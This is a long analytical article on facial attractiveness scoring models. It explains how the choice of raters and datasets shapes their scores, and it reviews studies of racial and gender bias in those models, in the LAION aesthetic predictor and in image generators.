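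Hume was writing mainly about literature. Faces are a harder case because, if two experienced judges disagree about a nose, there is no key at the bottom of the barrel to prove one of them right. Hume allows that neither side is at fault when a disagreement comes from differences in temperament or from the customs of an age or country. These two sources correspond closely to private and cultural taste.

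Under Hume's theory, a simple average of ratings also seems an odd standard, because it gives careless or prejudiced raters the same weight as careful ones. Beauty.AI's similarity judge, MADIS, came closer to Hume's method, since it relied on faces that modelling agents and casting directors had chosen. Those professionals have plenty of practice and have compared thousands of faces. But they probably do not meet Hume's last condition, freedom from prejudice, because their industry has kept the same narrow ideal for 25 years.

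## How a set of rated faces fixes whose taste a model learns

Hume wanted to identify good judges before trusting their verdict, but people who build rating models seldom do this. They recruit whoever they can get, often a few dozen young volunteers or paid workers, and training makes those people's average taste the model's standard.

### Why a model learns the average taste

Suppose *n* people give a face the ratings r₁ to rₙ, and the program has to answer with a single score *s*. Training looks for the score with the smallest total squared error:

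(s − r₁)² + (s − r₂)² + … + (s − rₙ)² = n(s − m)² + D

Here *m* is the mean rating, and *D* is the sum of the ratings' squared distances from that mean. *D* measures how much the raters disagree. It doesn't depend on *s*, so the total is smallest when *s* equals *m*.

A network trained on thousands of faces gives similar scores to faces it represents similarly, rather than storing a separate mean rating for each one. With enough pictures, its score for a new face therefore approaches the average rating the pool of raters would give to faces of that kind.

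If the pool contains several communities, this average is a weighted sum:

s = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each *m* is one community's mean rating of the face, and each *w* is that community's share of the ratings. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose one community rates face A at 7 and face B at 5, and another rates A at 4 and B at 7. If *w* is the first community's share of the raters, A's average score is 4 + 3w and B's is 7 − 2w.

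| Community one's share of the ratings | Face A | Face B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 | B |
| 60% | 5.8 | 5.8 | Tie |
| 80% | 6.4 | 5.4 | A |

A scores higher than B only if community one supplies more than 60% of the ratings. Someone who sees only the scores, 6.4 and 5.4, cannot tell that everyone in community two prefers B, or that recruiting a different mix of raters would have reversed the result.

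The more the two communities disagree about a face, the more the mix of raters affects its score. Raising community one's share of the raters by ten percentage points changes the score by a tenth of the difference between the two communities' ratings. If the communities have the same taste, the mix makes no difference.

The choice of error measure also determines how much a minority's ratings count. If the programmers minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best score is the median rating, so the larger community's ratings decide the score. With 55% of the ratings from community one, squared error gives A 5.65 and B 5.9, so B comes first. Absolute error gives A 7 and B 5, so A comes first.

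### The first attractiveness predictors

A group at Tel-Aviv University was already training programs on people's average ratings in 2006, using two sets of 92 portraits, and its predictions correlated with those ratings at about 0.6. Kagian, Dror and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.82 on a similar set in *A Humanlike Predictor of Facial Attractiveness*. They had 28 people rate photographs of 91 young white American women on a scale of 1 to 7. They described each face by the distances and slopes between 84 points, along with its symmetry, skin smoothness, and hair and skin colour.

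On average, the program's ratings were closer to the human raters' than any individual person's were, so in this respect the predictor was not humanlike, despite the paper's title. An average tends to be closer to each person's ratings than other people's ratings are. If people's ratings depart from the average independently, the squared distance between two people's ratings is about twice the squared distance between one person's ratings and the average.

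The program also learned a preference that nobody had programmed. Kagian and colleagues made two versions of each face, one by mirroring the right half and the other by mirroring the left. The program scored the right-half version higher for 63 of the 91 women. An earlier experiment had found the same preference in people. A model can therefore learn preferences that its raters don't know they have and that its developers would not think to look for.

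Later collections were larger but still narrow. Liang and colleagues' survey of the field lists seven sets, including their own, and four of them contain only women. For *SCUT-FBP*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2015) collected ratings of 500 Asian women, and their deep network reached a correlation of 0.82. The figure for the American women nine years earlier was the same, but the faces and raters were different, so the two results are weak evidence of which program was better.

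### Four routes for a regional standard

A regional standard of beauty can enter a model through the choice of faces, the choice of raters, the features the network learned in earlier training, and the use of the finished model on photographs unlike those it learned from.

The choice of faces limits what a model can learn. The program measured skin colour, but the 91 American women had such similar skin colour that there was almost no variation to learn from. A model like this can be badly wrong about faces unlike those it was trained on. Suppose that in a set of pale faces, each step darker on a colour scale goes with a rating 0.05 points lower, perhaps because the darker photographs were badly lit. A simple linear model would take a full point off a face 20 steps darker, although nobody had rated such a face.

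There is good evidence that the choice of raters matters. *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* reports a study in which 600 people in China, France, India, Japan and South Africa judged photographs of 180 women, 36 from each of five ethnic groups. The attractiveness scores depended on the rater's ethnicity, the photographed woman's ethnicity, and the combination of the two. The combination matters because if raters from different places respond differently to different groups of faces, changing the pool of raters can move whole groups of faces up or down the ranking. Switching to raters who were merely stricter would lower every score alike and leave the ranking as it was.

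The influence of earlier training is harder to trace, because nobody rates faces at that stage. Liang and colleagues and Hamel and Busch both started with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. While only the last layer of such a network is being adjusted, its beauty score is a weighted sum of features it learned for telling objects apart. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* argues that anyone who uses such a network inherits some of the choices and values of the people who assembled ImageNet. This is plausible, because if those features capture small differences between some faces better than between others, adjusting the last layer can't fully correct the problem, whatever ratings are used. But the paper doesn't measure how much this affects beauty scores.

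The last route involves using a model on new kinds of pictures. The models in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* show how much a good test result can depend on familiar material. Scores from the model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 correlated at 0.92 with the ratings of faces held back from that set, but at only 0.48 with ratings by 550 American adults. For the model trained on MEBeauty, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The Americans saw oval crops without hair, and more than half of the pictures were AI-generated, so the drops reflect a change in both raters and pictures.

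### Three reference sets in common use

Several of the studies in this field rely on the same three reference sets.

| | SCUT-FBP5500 | MEBeauty | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 5,500 | About 2,500 | 202,599 |
| People shown | Asian and Caucasian women and men | Women and men of six ethnic groups | 10,177 celebrities |
| Raters | 60 volunteers in China, aged 18 to 27 | 593 people, most of unrecorded background | 50 paid workers from mainland China, aged 20 to 30 |
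| Label | Average score from 1 to 5 | Average score from 1 to 10 | "Attractive": yes or no |

So young adults in China supplied the standard of beauty for two of the three sets, including by far the largest. Developers elsewhere who train a model on either set are teaching it those young adults' taste, perhaps without knowing it.

SCUT-FBP5500 has 4,000 Asian faces and 1,500 Caucasian ones, split equally between women and men. All the faces are frontal with a neutral expression. The volunteers rated Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men as four separate batches. That makes comparisons between the groups risky, because people tend to judge a face against the others they have just seen. A score of 3 might mean "average for this batch", so the same score could reflect different judgments in different batches. A model trained on all four batches at once learns from the scores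 as if they were all on the same scale.

Liang and colleagues also compared the male and female volunteers' ratings. They report that the two groups agreed more closely on Asian faces than on Caucasian ones, and link this to research suggesting that people judge faces of their own race better. Their figures support this difference only for men's faces, where the correlation among all volunteers was 0.78 for Asians and 0.74 for Caucasians. For women's faces, it was 0.79 for both.

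Irina Lebedeva, Yi Guo and Fangli Ying tried to make a more diverse set with MEBeauty. They included Black, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, and sought raters from different social and cultural backgrounds. Lebedeva later removed duplicates and unusable files and re-released the set with the same ratings. Hamel and Busch write that about 300 people rated each picture, but this seems to be wrong, since Lebedeva's page for MEBeauty lists 68,868 attractiveness ratings from 593 people, or about 28 per face.

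The 28 raters differed from face to face, so a face could score well because its raters were generous. The new release corrects for this, which changes some scores by as much as 1.2 points out of 10. It doesn't correct for taste, which also varies from panel to panel. If the pool in the earlier example were evenly split and 28 people rated each face, community one's share of a panel would typically fall between 40% and 60%, enough to move face A's score by about 0.3 points in either direction.

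The sex, ethnicity and age fields are empty for most of the raters, so nobody can work out the weights in the formula for the set that was meant to represent many cultures. Users know that the faces are diverse, but they have to take the diversity of the ratings largely on trust.

CelebA was built for recognising facial attributes, and "attractive" is one of its 40 yes-or-no labels. A model trained on that label learns to estimate how often the labellers would call a similar face attractive. The description of the workers in *Server, server in the cloud* came from one of the set's creators. The paper also calculates that each worker must have labelled about 70 pictures an hour, or nearly 50 attributes a minute. That seems too high, because fifty people working eight hours a day for three months would each need to label only six to eight pictures an hour, unless about ten people labelled each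 picture.

The labels still contain many mistakes. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found 12 attributes that people could label with at least 95% consistency, but even among these, the error rate for some values was as high as 40%. Researchers can correct a label for eyeglasses by looking at the photo again, but looking again to check the "attractive" label only adds another opinion.

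The labellers tagged women as attractive far more often than men. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 67.9% of the women's pictures in the training portion carry the tag, compared with 27.9% of the men's, and describes this as a bias against men. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, grouped the other labels that tend to occur together, such as youth with make-up, and signs of ageing with facial hair and formal clothes. Moving from the youthful group to the ageing one reduced the odds of being called attractive much more for women than for men, so the labellers apparently judged women by a narrower standard even though they called them attractive more often.

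In *Fairness GAN*, Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) classified each celebrity by hand as light-skinned or dark-skinned and trained a model on the "attractive" tag.

| Model's errors | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces it called unattractive | 31% | 19% |
| Untagged faces it called attractive | 12% | 20% |
| All errors | 18% | 20% |

The model made slightly fewer mistakes about dark-skinned people overall, but those mistakes tended to be unfavorable to them, while its mistakes about light-skinned people were more evenly split between favorable and unfavorable.

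Most of the difference was already in the labels. The error rates imply that about a third of the dark-skinned faces in the test had the tag, and about half of the light-skinned ones. This doesn't prove that the labellers preferred light skin, because the dark-skinned celebrities may, for example, have included more men, whom the labellers tagged much less often. Either way, the model would have learned to associate the tag with skin tone.

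### Hamel and Busch's comparison

Hamel and Busch expected a model trained on MEBeauty to be fairer than one trained on SCUT-FBP5500, because MEBeauty represents more ethnic groups. To test this, they trained the same kind of network separately on each dataset, with both sets of ratings put on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hamel and Busch used two criteria. *Distributional parity* requires a model's scores to be distributed alike across groups, which can be tested from the model's output alone. *Error parity* requires the same of the model's errors, the differences between its scores and people's ratings, so testing for it also requires human ratings. For both criteria, they counted a pair of groups as equal if a statistical test found no significant difference between them.

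Each model first scored the faces in the other's set, and both did considerably worse than on their own. On SCUT-FBP5500 faces, the average squared error was 0.008 for the model trained on that set and 0.028 for the one trained on MEBeauty. On MEBeauty faces, it was 0.013 for the model trained on MEBeauty and 0.024 for the one trained on SCUT-FBP5500. The SCUT-FBP5500 model's typical error on MEBeauty faces was thus about 0.15, or 1.4 points on the original ten-point scale.

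One pool rating more generously than the other explains little of this. The MEBeauty model overrated the SCUT-FBP5500 faces by about 0.06 on average, which accounts for only 0.004 of its squared error of 0.028. Most of the error came from mistakes on individual faces.

The model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 had no training faces labelled Black, Hispanic, Indian or Middle Eastern. On MEBeauty, it gave Middle Eastern and Caucasian faces the highest average scores, at 0.66 and 0.65, and Asian and Black faces the lowest, both at 0.56. Only two of the 15 pairs of groups met distributional parity, and three met error parity.

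Subtracting the model's average error from its average score gives the human raters' average for each group in these pictures. These averages are about 0.52 for Black faces, 0.58 for Asian, 0.59 for Middle Eastern, 0.62 for Caucasian and Indian, and 0.63 for Hispanic. The model therefore scored Black faces higher than people had, but they still tied for the lowest average. The gap between Caucasian and Black faces was about 0.10 in the human ratings and 0.09 in the model's scores.

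In the opposite test, the MEBeauty model gave the Asian and Caucasian faces in SCUT-FBP5500 nearly equal average scores, 0.593 and 0.588. Human raters had scored the Caucasian faces about 0.03 higher. The model overrated both groups, but the Asian faces more, so it failed error parity.

Finally, both models scored FairFace, the large collection whose seven racial groups are roughly balanced. These are the average scores:

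| Group | Trained on SCUT-FBP5500 | Place | Trained on MEBeauty | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 1 | 0.555 | 3 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 2 | 0.550 | 4 |
| White | 0.479 | 3= | 0.556 | 2 |
| Latino | 0.479 | 3= | 0.548 | 5 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 5 | 0.563 | 1 |
| Black | 0.460 | 6 | 0.525 | 7 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 7 | 0.547 | 6 |

Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven groups, the SCUT-FBP5500 model met distributional parity in one and the MEBeauty model in two, so MEBeauty's more diverse training set did not produce equal scores.

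The formula suggests why adding more varied faces might not be enough. Adding Black faces to a reference set lets a model predict more accurately how its raters would score Black faces, but it doesn't change the raters' preferences. If those raters give Black faces lower scores on average, as the MEBeauty raters did, an accurate model will predict lower scores too.

The order of the groups also changed with the training set. East Asian faces moved from fifth place to first, and Middle Eastern and Indian faces each dropped two places. Black and Southeast Asian faces stayed in the bottom two. Someone who used one model as a neutral measure of which group is most attractive would get a different answer by using the other.

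The model that learned from young people in China ranked Middle Eastern faces first and East Asian faces fifth, so the order doesn't simply follow the raters' ethnicity. The model may have extrapolated from the faces it was trained on. The Chinese men in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues liked a higher nose bridge, and a model that had learned this kind of preference from Asian and Caucasian faces might give high scores to other groups in which the feature is common. This is speculative, since Hamel and Busch did not examine which features raised the scores.

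### How much the gaps mean

The count of failed comparisons makes the models look worse than the averages do. Hamel and Busch scored 84,729 FairFace pictures, about 12,000 per group. With that many pictures, a gap of 0.025 standard deviations is statistically significant. With 100 faces per group, the gap would have to be about 0.28 standard deviations, and the same models would probably have passed many more comparisons. Counting significant differences is therefore a bad way to measure unfairness, because a developer could improve the result by testing on fewer pictures.

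A better measure is how much of the variation in scores is associated with race. Hamel and Busch used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the faces by score and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ. Dividing the test statistic by the number of faces minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups. This share is about 2% for each model, and the rest is variation within groups.

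Small gaps in scores can still decide a contest, as the earlier calculation for Beauty.AI showed. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* used separately trained models to audit image generators, and also ran them on photographs of real people, mostly from FairFace. White faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations with the SCUT-FBP5500 model, 0.38 with the MEBeauty model and 0.03 with the CelebA model. On the same assumptions as the Beauty.AI calculation, if 0.8% of White entrants passed the cut-off, a Black entrant would have about half a White entrant's chance of winning under the SCUT-FBP5500 model and about a third under the MEBeauty model, even though MEBeauty has more kinds of faces.

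A more serious weakness of the FairFace test is the lack of human beauty ratings in the collection. Hamel and Busch could check whether the scores differed between groups, but not whether they differed from the ratings people would have given. The photographs come from Flickr, and the groups may differ in expression, lighting, picture quality or mix of ages, so a fair judge could give two groups different averages. Whether equal averages are the right goal is a separate question.

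For the same reason, FairFace can't support Hamel and Busch's conclusion that the models amplify society's prejudices. They cite the fall in the share of pairs meeting parity, from 13.3% on MEBeauty to 4.8% on FairFace, but FairFace has more than 30 times as many pictures, so the tests would have found more differences even if the gaps had stayed the same. The SCUT-FBP5500 model's gap between White and Black faces shrank from 0.09 on MEBeauty to 0.02 on FairFace. To show amplification, researchers would need to compare a model's gap with the human raters' gap on the same pictures. This is possible on MEBeauty, where the two gaps between Caucasian and Black faces were about equal.

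It is also unclear which difference between the training sets changed the order of the groups, because SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty differ in their faces, raters, rating scales and styles of photograph. The human averages alone can't explain the new order. MEBeauty's raters gave Asian faces the second-lowest average of the six groups, but the model trained on their ratings put East Asian faces first on FairFace. Some groups with close scores, such as White at 0.556 and Middle Eastern at 0.555, might also swap places if the researchers retrained the network from a different random start.

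An experiment could isolate the raters' influence by having two communities rate the same faces and training one model on each set of ratings. Any lasting difference between the models would come from the raters. The cross-cultural study with 600 raters collected ratings this way, but its 180 faces are too few to train a deep network well.

Hamel and Busch recommend balancing the faces in future sets and recruiting raters in proportions that match the population a model will serve. Matching raters to the population would at least make someone choose the weights deliberately, but the weights still wouldn't be neutral. In the worked example, face B would win in a country where the two communities are equally large, and face A would win where community one makes up 70% of the population. A minority of 10% would still have only a tenth of the weight.

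A more flexible solution is to publish individual ratings with the raters' backgrounds, so that developers can train a model for each community or report where communities disagree. The new release of MEBeauty includes every individual rating but is missing most of the raters' backgrounds, so developers can model one person's taste more easily than one community's.

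## Beauty scores in the making of image generators

A model that rates faces applies its raters' taste only to the people it scores. That taste can spread much further if developers use a scoring model to choose an image generator's training pictures, because the scores then shape what the generator can produce, even though its users never see them.

The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an *aesthetic predictor*, which is a model that scores how pleasing any picture is, not only pictures of faces. The German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded LAION, a non-profit, in 2021. It had compiled links to 5.86 billion captioned pictures on the web, and in 2022 Schuhmann built the predictor to pick out the good-looking ones.

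### From an embedding to a cut-off

The predictor scores a picture from its *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. The embedding comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. One half of CLIP turns a picture into 768 numbers, and the other half does the same for a text. Training adjusted both halves until a picture's numbers were closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. A photograph of a bride therefore gets numbers close to those for the words "a bride". The embedding captures a picture's style and lighting as well as its subject, because captions describe all of these.

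The predictor then turns the 768 numbers, x₁ to x₇₆₈, into one score:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *s* is close to the 1-to-10 ratings people gave when asked how much they liked an image. The published model has several layers, but they are all linear, so together they are equivalent to one weighted sum like this.

A simplified example with three numbers per picture shows how a picture's subject can affect whether it is kept. Suppose *b* is 5 and the weights are 3, −2 and 1. A picture with the numbers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 6.8. Another with the same first and third numbers but a second number of 0.4 scores 6.4. A cut-off of 6.5 keeps only the first picture. If the second number tends to be higher for sculptures than for paintings, the cut-off will remove many sculptures, even though nobody intended this.

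In the last step, the developer keeps every picture above a chosen score. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) lists the collections he drew this way from 2.37 billion pictures with English captions.

| Lowest score kept | Pictures kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version of this widely used open image generator on the pictures that scored at least 5. Other researchers have used the 6.5 collection to refine generators. The 6.5 cut-off keeps about one picture in 3,800, whereas Beauty.AI chose about one entrant in 136. With a cut-off this strict, even a small difference in average score between two kinds of picture can nearly eliminate the lower-scoring kind.

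Researchers also use the predictor to evaluate finished generators, for example by counting how many of a generator's pictures score above 6.5. They can therefore grade a generator with the same predictor that was used to select its training pictures.

### The raters and the founder's choices

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how Schuhmann made the predictor. They worked from code, blog posts and an unlisted video they found through LAION's public chat server. The ratings came from three sets.

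| Training set | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Schuhmann gives 176,000 for the Simulacra set because he was counting pairs of a picture and a rating, and 146,372 pictures with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about that many pairs. His figure of 15,000 for the logos is harder to reconcile with the table.

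Photographers rated 60% of the pictures and cast nearly all the individual votes, but the predictor learned from one average score per picture. An enthusiast who was the only person to rate a generated picture therefore had as much influence on the model as about 210 photographers voting on a photograph. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the Simulacra ratings, which covered a third of the training pictures.

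John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected the Simulacra ratings with a bot on the chat platform Discord. He explains in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, written under the name JD-P, that the data should help to guide generated pictures towards what people prefer. He acknowledges in the set's documentation that the raters were largely Western, educated and rich, and warns that their taste would lean towards science, fantasy and the "nerdy".

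The photographers' scores have a different problem because members of the contest site judged how good a photograph was for a given theme, not how much they liked it in general. Pictures for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so a model that ignores the theme may learn that frightening pictures are bad. The AVA paper also reported that unconventional photographs divided the voters. The dataset therefore includes the full spread of votes, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages.

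Schuhmann made the remaining choices by eye. Some of the more complex networks he tried predicted people's ratings slightly better, but he preferred the simple linear model because its ranking of LAION's pictures looked most appealing "in our subjective view". He used each training set once, without giving any extra weight, because that suited his "subjective taste".

More than 50 million votes by other people determined most of what the predictor learned, so Taylor and colleagues go too far when they conclude that Schuhmann designed it to the taste of one white, Western man. But when the ratings favoured one model and Schuhmann preferred another, he did choose the one he preferred. He also seems to have regarded the predictor as a rough first attempt and asked for volunteers to improve it. By January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

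### Which pictures pass

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to find out what it scores highly. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and none of them came from the Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. If every department's pictures had reached that score at the same rate, about 23 would have come from these three.

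Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western taste. Results from the other departments complicate that explanation. None of the 30,011 pictures of Greek and Roman art scored above 6.5 either, nor did any of medieval art. European sculpture and decorative arts had one out of 37,709. The Asian department had 60, compared with 35 for European paintings. Nearly all the high-scoring Asian works were Japanese woodblock prints by Hokusai or Hiroshige.

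A preference for flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects fits these results better, and Taylor and colleagues mention it as a partial explanation. The filter can still do harm, because if a museum represents a culture mainly through carvings, pots and textiles, rejecting photographs of objects will remove most of that culture's work.

The first version of Stable Diffusion used the lower cut-off of 5. That would still have removed at least half of the pictures in each of 15 of the museum's 19 departments, because the median score in those departments was below 5.

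On a second collection of 81,444 artworks, mostly modern and Western, the predictor gave higher scores to landscapes, city views and portraits. It scored 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, at 6.5 or higher, but only one of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor mainly measures photorealism, but that isn't quite right, because Impressionist paintings scored as high as realist ones.

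The researchers also searched the captions of the web pictures for words that refer to groups of people. They compared how often each word appeared in the captions of pictures scoring above 6.5 with how often it would appear there by chance. Words for women, Christians, Hindus and Buddhists appeared more often than expected, while words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims appeared less often.

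Taylor and colleagues see a "male gaze" in the preference for women. The artworks offer some evidence against this. A filter that favoured pictures made to please men should have let through a larger share of nudes, but only three of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or more, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

The results for race are even harder to interpret. Captions that mention Asian or African people were more likely to pass than captions that mention Europeans, Caucasians or Latinos. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may score pictures of Asian and African people higher, or that captions may seldom mention that someone is white because people treat whiteness as the default. Some of these captions may also describe landscapes rather than people, such as an "African sunset", and the predictor scores landscapes highly.

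The caption search also started from pictures that had already scored 4.5, so it cannot show whom the first cut removed.

None of this shows whether the predictor gives attractive faces higher scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* tested that more directly. The researchers took 100 celebrity portraits, used software to change one of 40 features at a time, such as hair colour or apparent attractiveness, and scored the results. The features most strongly correlated with a high score from the LAION predictor were blond hair, a pointy nose and earrings. Attractiveness was not among the top five, and the researchers saw no clear pattern. Higher scores for blond hair could still change the ethnic mix of the faces that pass, but the experiment did not test this, and the correlations were below 0.4.

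### Faces from prompts that never mention beauty

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* examines the faces that generators produce. The researchers gave the same prompts to 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. Each prompt asked for a person of a given group, sex and occupation, such as a Nigerian female lawyer, facing the camera. The prompts covered 14 racial, ethnic and national groups and eight occupations, and none mentioned looks. Together with some extra prompts that left out one of the three terms, they produced 51,300 faces.

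Three automated measures, trained on SCUT-FBP5500, MEBeauty and CelebA, scored the generated faces an average of 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations above photographs of real people.

These gaps depend heavily on which real people the generated faces are compared with. Most of the photographs were ordinary pictures from FairFace. Compared with only the photographs in MEBeauty, a collection made for studying beauty, the generated faces had no clear advantage on either of the first two measures. Compared with the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits, their advantages on those measures were 1.98 and 1.08 standard deviations. So the generated faces are better-looking than the faces in most ordinary photographs, but not necessarily better-looking than those in a collection made for studying beauty.

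Human ratings support the general result. The researchers asked 550 American adults to rate 1,374 of the generated and real faces from 1 to 7. The photographs of real faces averaged 3.10, and each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

Automated measures and human ratings give conflicting evidence about whether the problem is getting smaller. Between versions 6 and 8, Midjourney's advantage over photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36 on the automated measures, but rose from 0.97 points to 1.62 in the human ratings. The programs learned from photographs of real people and may miss whatever makes the newest generated faces appealing. A developer who relied on them to check for progress could be badly misled.

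The differences between groups were also large. The measures differed on which group ranked highest, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces were the lowest three on each. The MEBeauty measure scored women almost a standard deviation above men, while the SCUT-FBP5500 measure scored men slightly higher.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores within groups. Nigerian faces scored lower than Black ones, Mexican faces lower than Hispanic or Latino ones, and Indian faces lower than South Asian ones. The generators evidently produce different faces for a nationality than for the broader group that includes it.

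### Could the measures be biased?

The measures themselves might prefer White faces, in which case the gaps would reflect the scoring models more than the generators. The researchers checked this by scoring real photographs with the same measures. The gaps below are in points on each measure's own scale. The CelebA measure runs only from 0 to 1, so its gap of 0.17 is 17% of the scale.

| Measure trained on | White–Black gap, photographs | White–Black gap, generated faces | White–Nigerian gap, generated faces |
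|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

On all three measures, the gap was much wider among generated faces than among real ones. The researchers then compared each group's generated faces with photographs of the same group. If a measure unfairly took 0.2 points off every Black face, it would lower the scores of both sets equally, and the penalty would cancel out. White faces still gained more from being generated than Black faces did, by 0.73, 0.69 and 0.45 standard deviations.

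This is good evidence that the generators contribute to the gap, but it doesn't rule out that the measures contribute too. The correction removes only a penalty that is the same for generated and real faces. If smooth skin or studio lighting raises a measure's score more for a White face than for a Black one, the gap would be wider in generated pictures, which have plenty of both, even if the generator treated the groups alike.

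The researchers also tested whether visible features explained the gap. Adjusting for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur reduced the White–Black gap by only 6% on the first measure and not at all on the second. Adding 38 more features, such as make-up and nose shape, still left 77% of the gap on the first measure and 99% on the second. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be mainly a penalty for darker skin as such, although a program's estimate of skin lightness is rough and may understate its influence. On the CelebA measure the gap disappeared, but the same model supplied both the attractiveness score and the extra features, so the adjustment may have removed the gap without explaining it.

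Another weakness is that the measures match human opinion only modestly, as described earlier. Before the study, the researchers decided that their main measure, which was trained on SCUT-FBP5500, should correlate with the human ratings at 0.50 or more. It fell just short. They reported the failure and based their claims about what people find attractive on the human ratings instead.

### Attractiveness and virtue in Stable Diffusion

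People tend to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues such as honesty or intelligence, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. It is one source of *lookism*, unequal treatment based on physical appearance. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked whether image generators also link good looks to unrelated virtues.

Doh and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt described a front photo of an Asian, Black or White woman or man who was, for example, attractive, trustworthy or unintelligent. A neutral set of prompts left out the adjective. The researchers turned each face into an embedding and measured the distances between the embeddings. If a group's "trustworthy" faces are on average closer to its "attractive" faces than to its "unattractive" ones, the generator depicts trustworthiness and attractiveness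 similarly for that group.

In both versions, happy, intelligent, sociable and trustworthy people resembled attractive ones, and people with the opposite traits resembled unattractive ones. CLIP and a face-recognition network gave results in the same direction, and all but one, for sociable Asian men, were statistically significant.

In version 2.1, the neutral faces were generally closer to the unattractive faces. In version 3.5, as measured by CLIP, neutral women had moved closer to the attractive faces, but neutral men had not. A user who asks the newer version for a woman, without mentioning her looks, is therefore more likely to get a face like those it generates for attractive women.

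However, the link between virtue and beauty may be weaker than it seems. Nobody rated these faces, so "attractive" means whatever the generator draws for that word. The words "unattractive", "unhappy" and "untrustworthy" are all negative, and a generator might draw the same scowl for all three. If it draws both attractive and trustworthy people smiling, their faces will be similar even if it hasn't learned any particular standard of beauty.

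Some of the differences go beyond expression. In version 3.5, "unhappy" women also looked older and less groomed and wore no make-up. In both versions, positive words tended to produce younger faces.

Programs that classify people by sex also misclassified many of the generated faces. One of them, InsightFace, recognised only 12.3% of the "unhappy" women from version 3.5 as women, and only 1% of the Black women among them. Its accuracy on men never fell below 72.5% for any trait. Doh and colleagues regard this as a second harm, in which women who don't fit a beauty ideal also become harder for software to recognise. But they counted an answer as correct if it matched the word in the prompt, so some of the errors may have arisen because the generator drew women with masculine faces.

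### What could have caused the gaps

Nobody has shown that aesthetic filtering caused the gaps between groups in generated faces. The predictor gives high scores to a narrow range of images, and it selected training data for a major generator, but several other causes could produce the same gaps. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* explicitly leaves the question open.

The audit's own figures give some reason to doubt that filtering is the main cause of the gaps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 belongs to the first generation of the model, which is the best-documented case of training on the filtered pictures. On both main measures it had the second-smallest White–Black gap of all 27 systems, at 0.26 and 0.24 points. According to Taylor and colleagues, the makers of PixArt-Sigma also used the predictor, on a company's internal pictures. That generator's gaps were close to the average.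 This comparison is crude, because the systems differ in many ways and most companies no longer disclose how they choose their data.

Generators may also make faces more attractive without any filter of this kind. StyleGAN2, an older face generator, was trained on a collection of photographs called FFHQ, and its faces scored about 0.4 standard deviations above those photographs on the two main measures. One plausible reason is that generators tend to draw typical faces, which people find attractive. The evidence is limited, though, because only 211 StyleGAN2 faces were suitable for the comparison.

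The tuning that follows the main training is a stronger candidate than filtering. Developers often adjust a generator with a *reward model*, which predicts which pictures people will prefer. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* shows how beauty can get into such a model. In one experiment, 47 people ranked faces they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, they tended to rank faces they found attractive higher, including when they were asked only about image quality. In the test with edited portraits, attractiveness was the feature most strongly linked to a high score for four of the five reward models.

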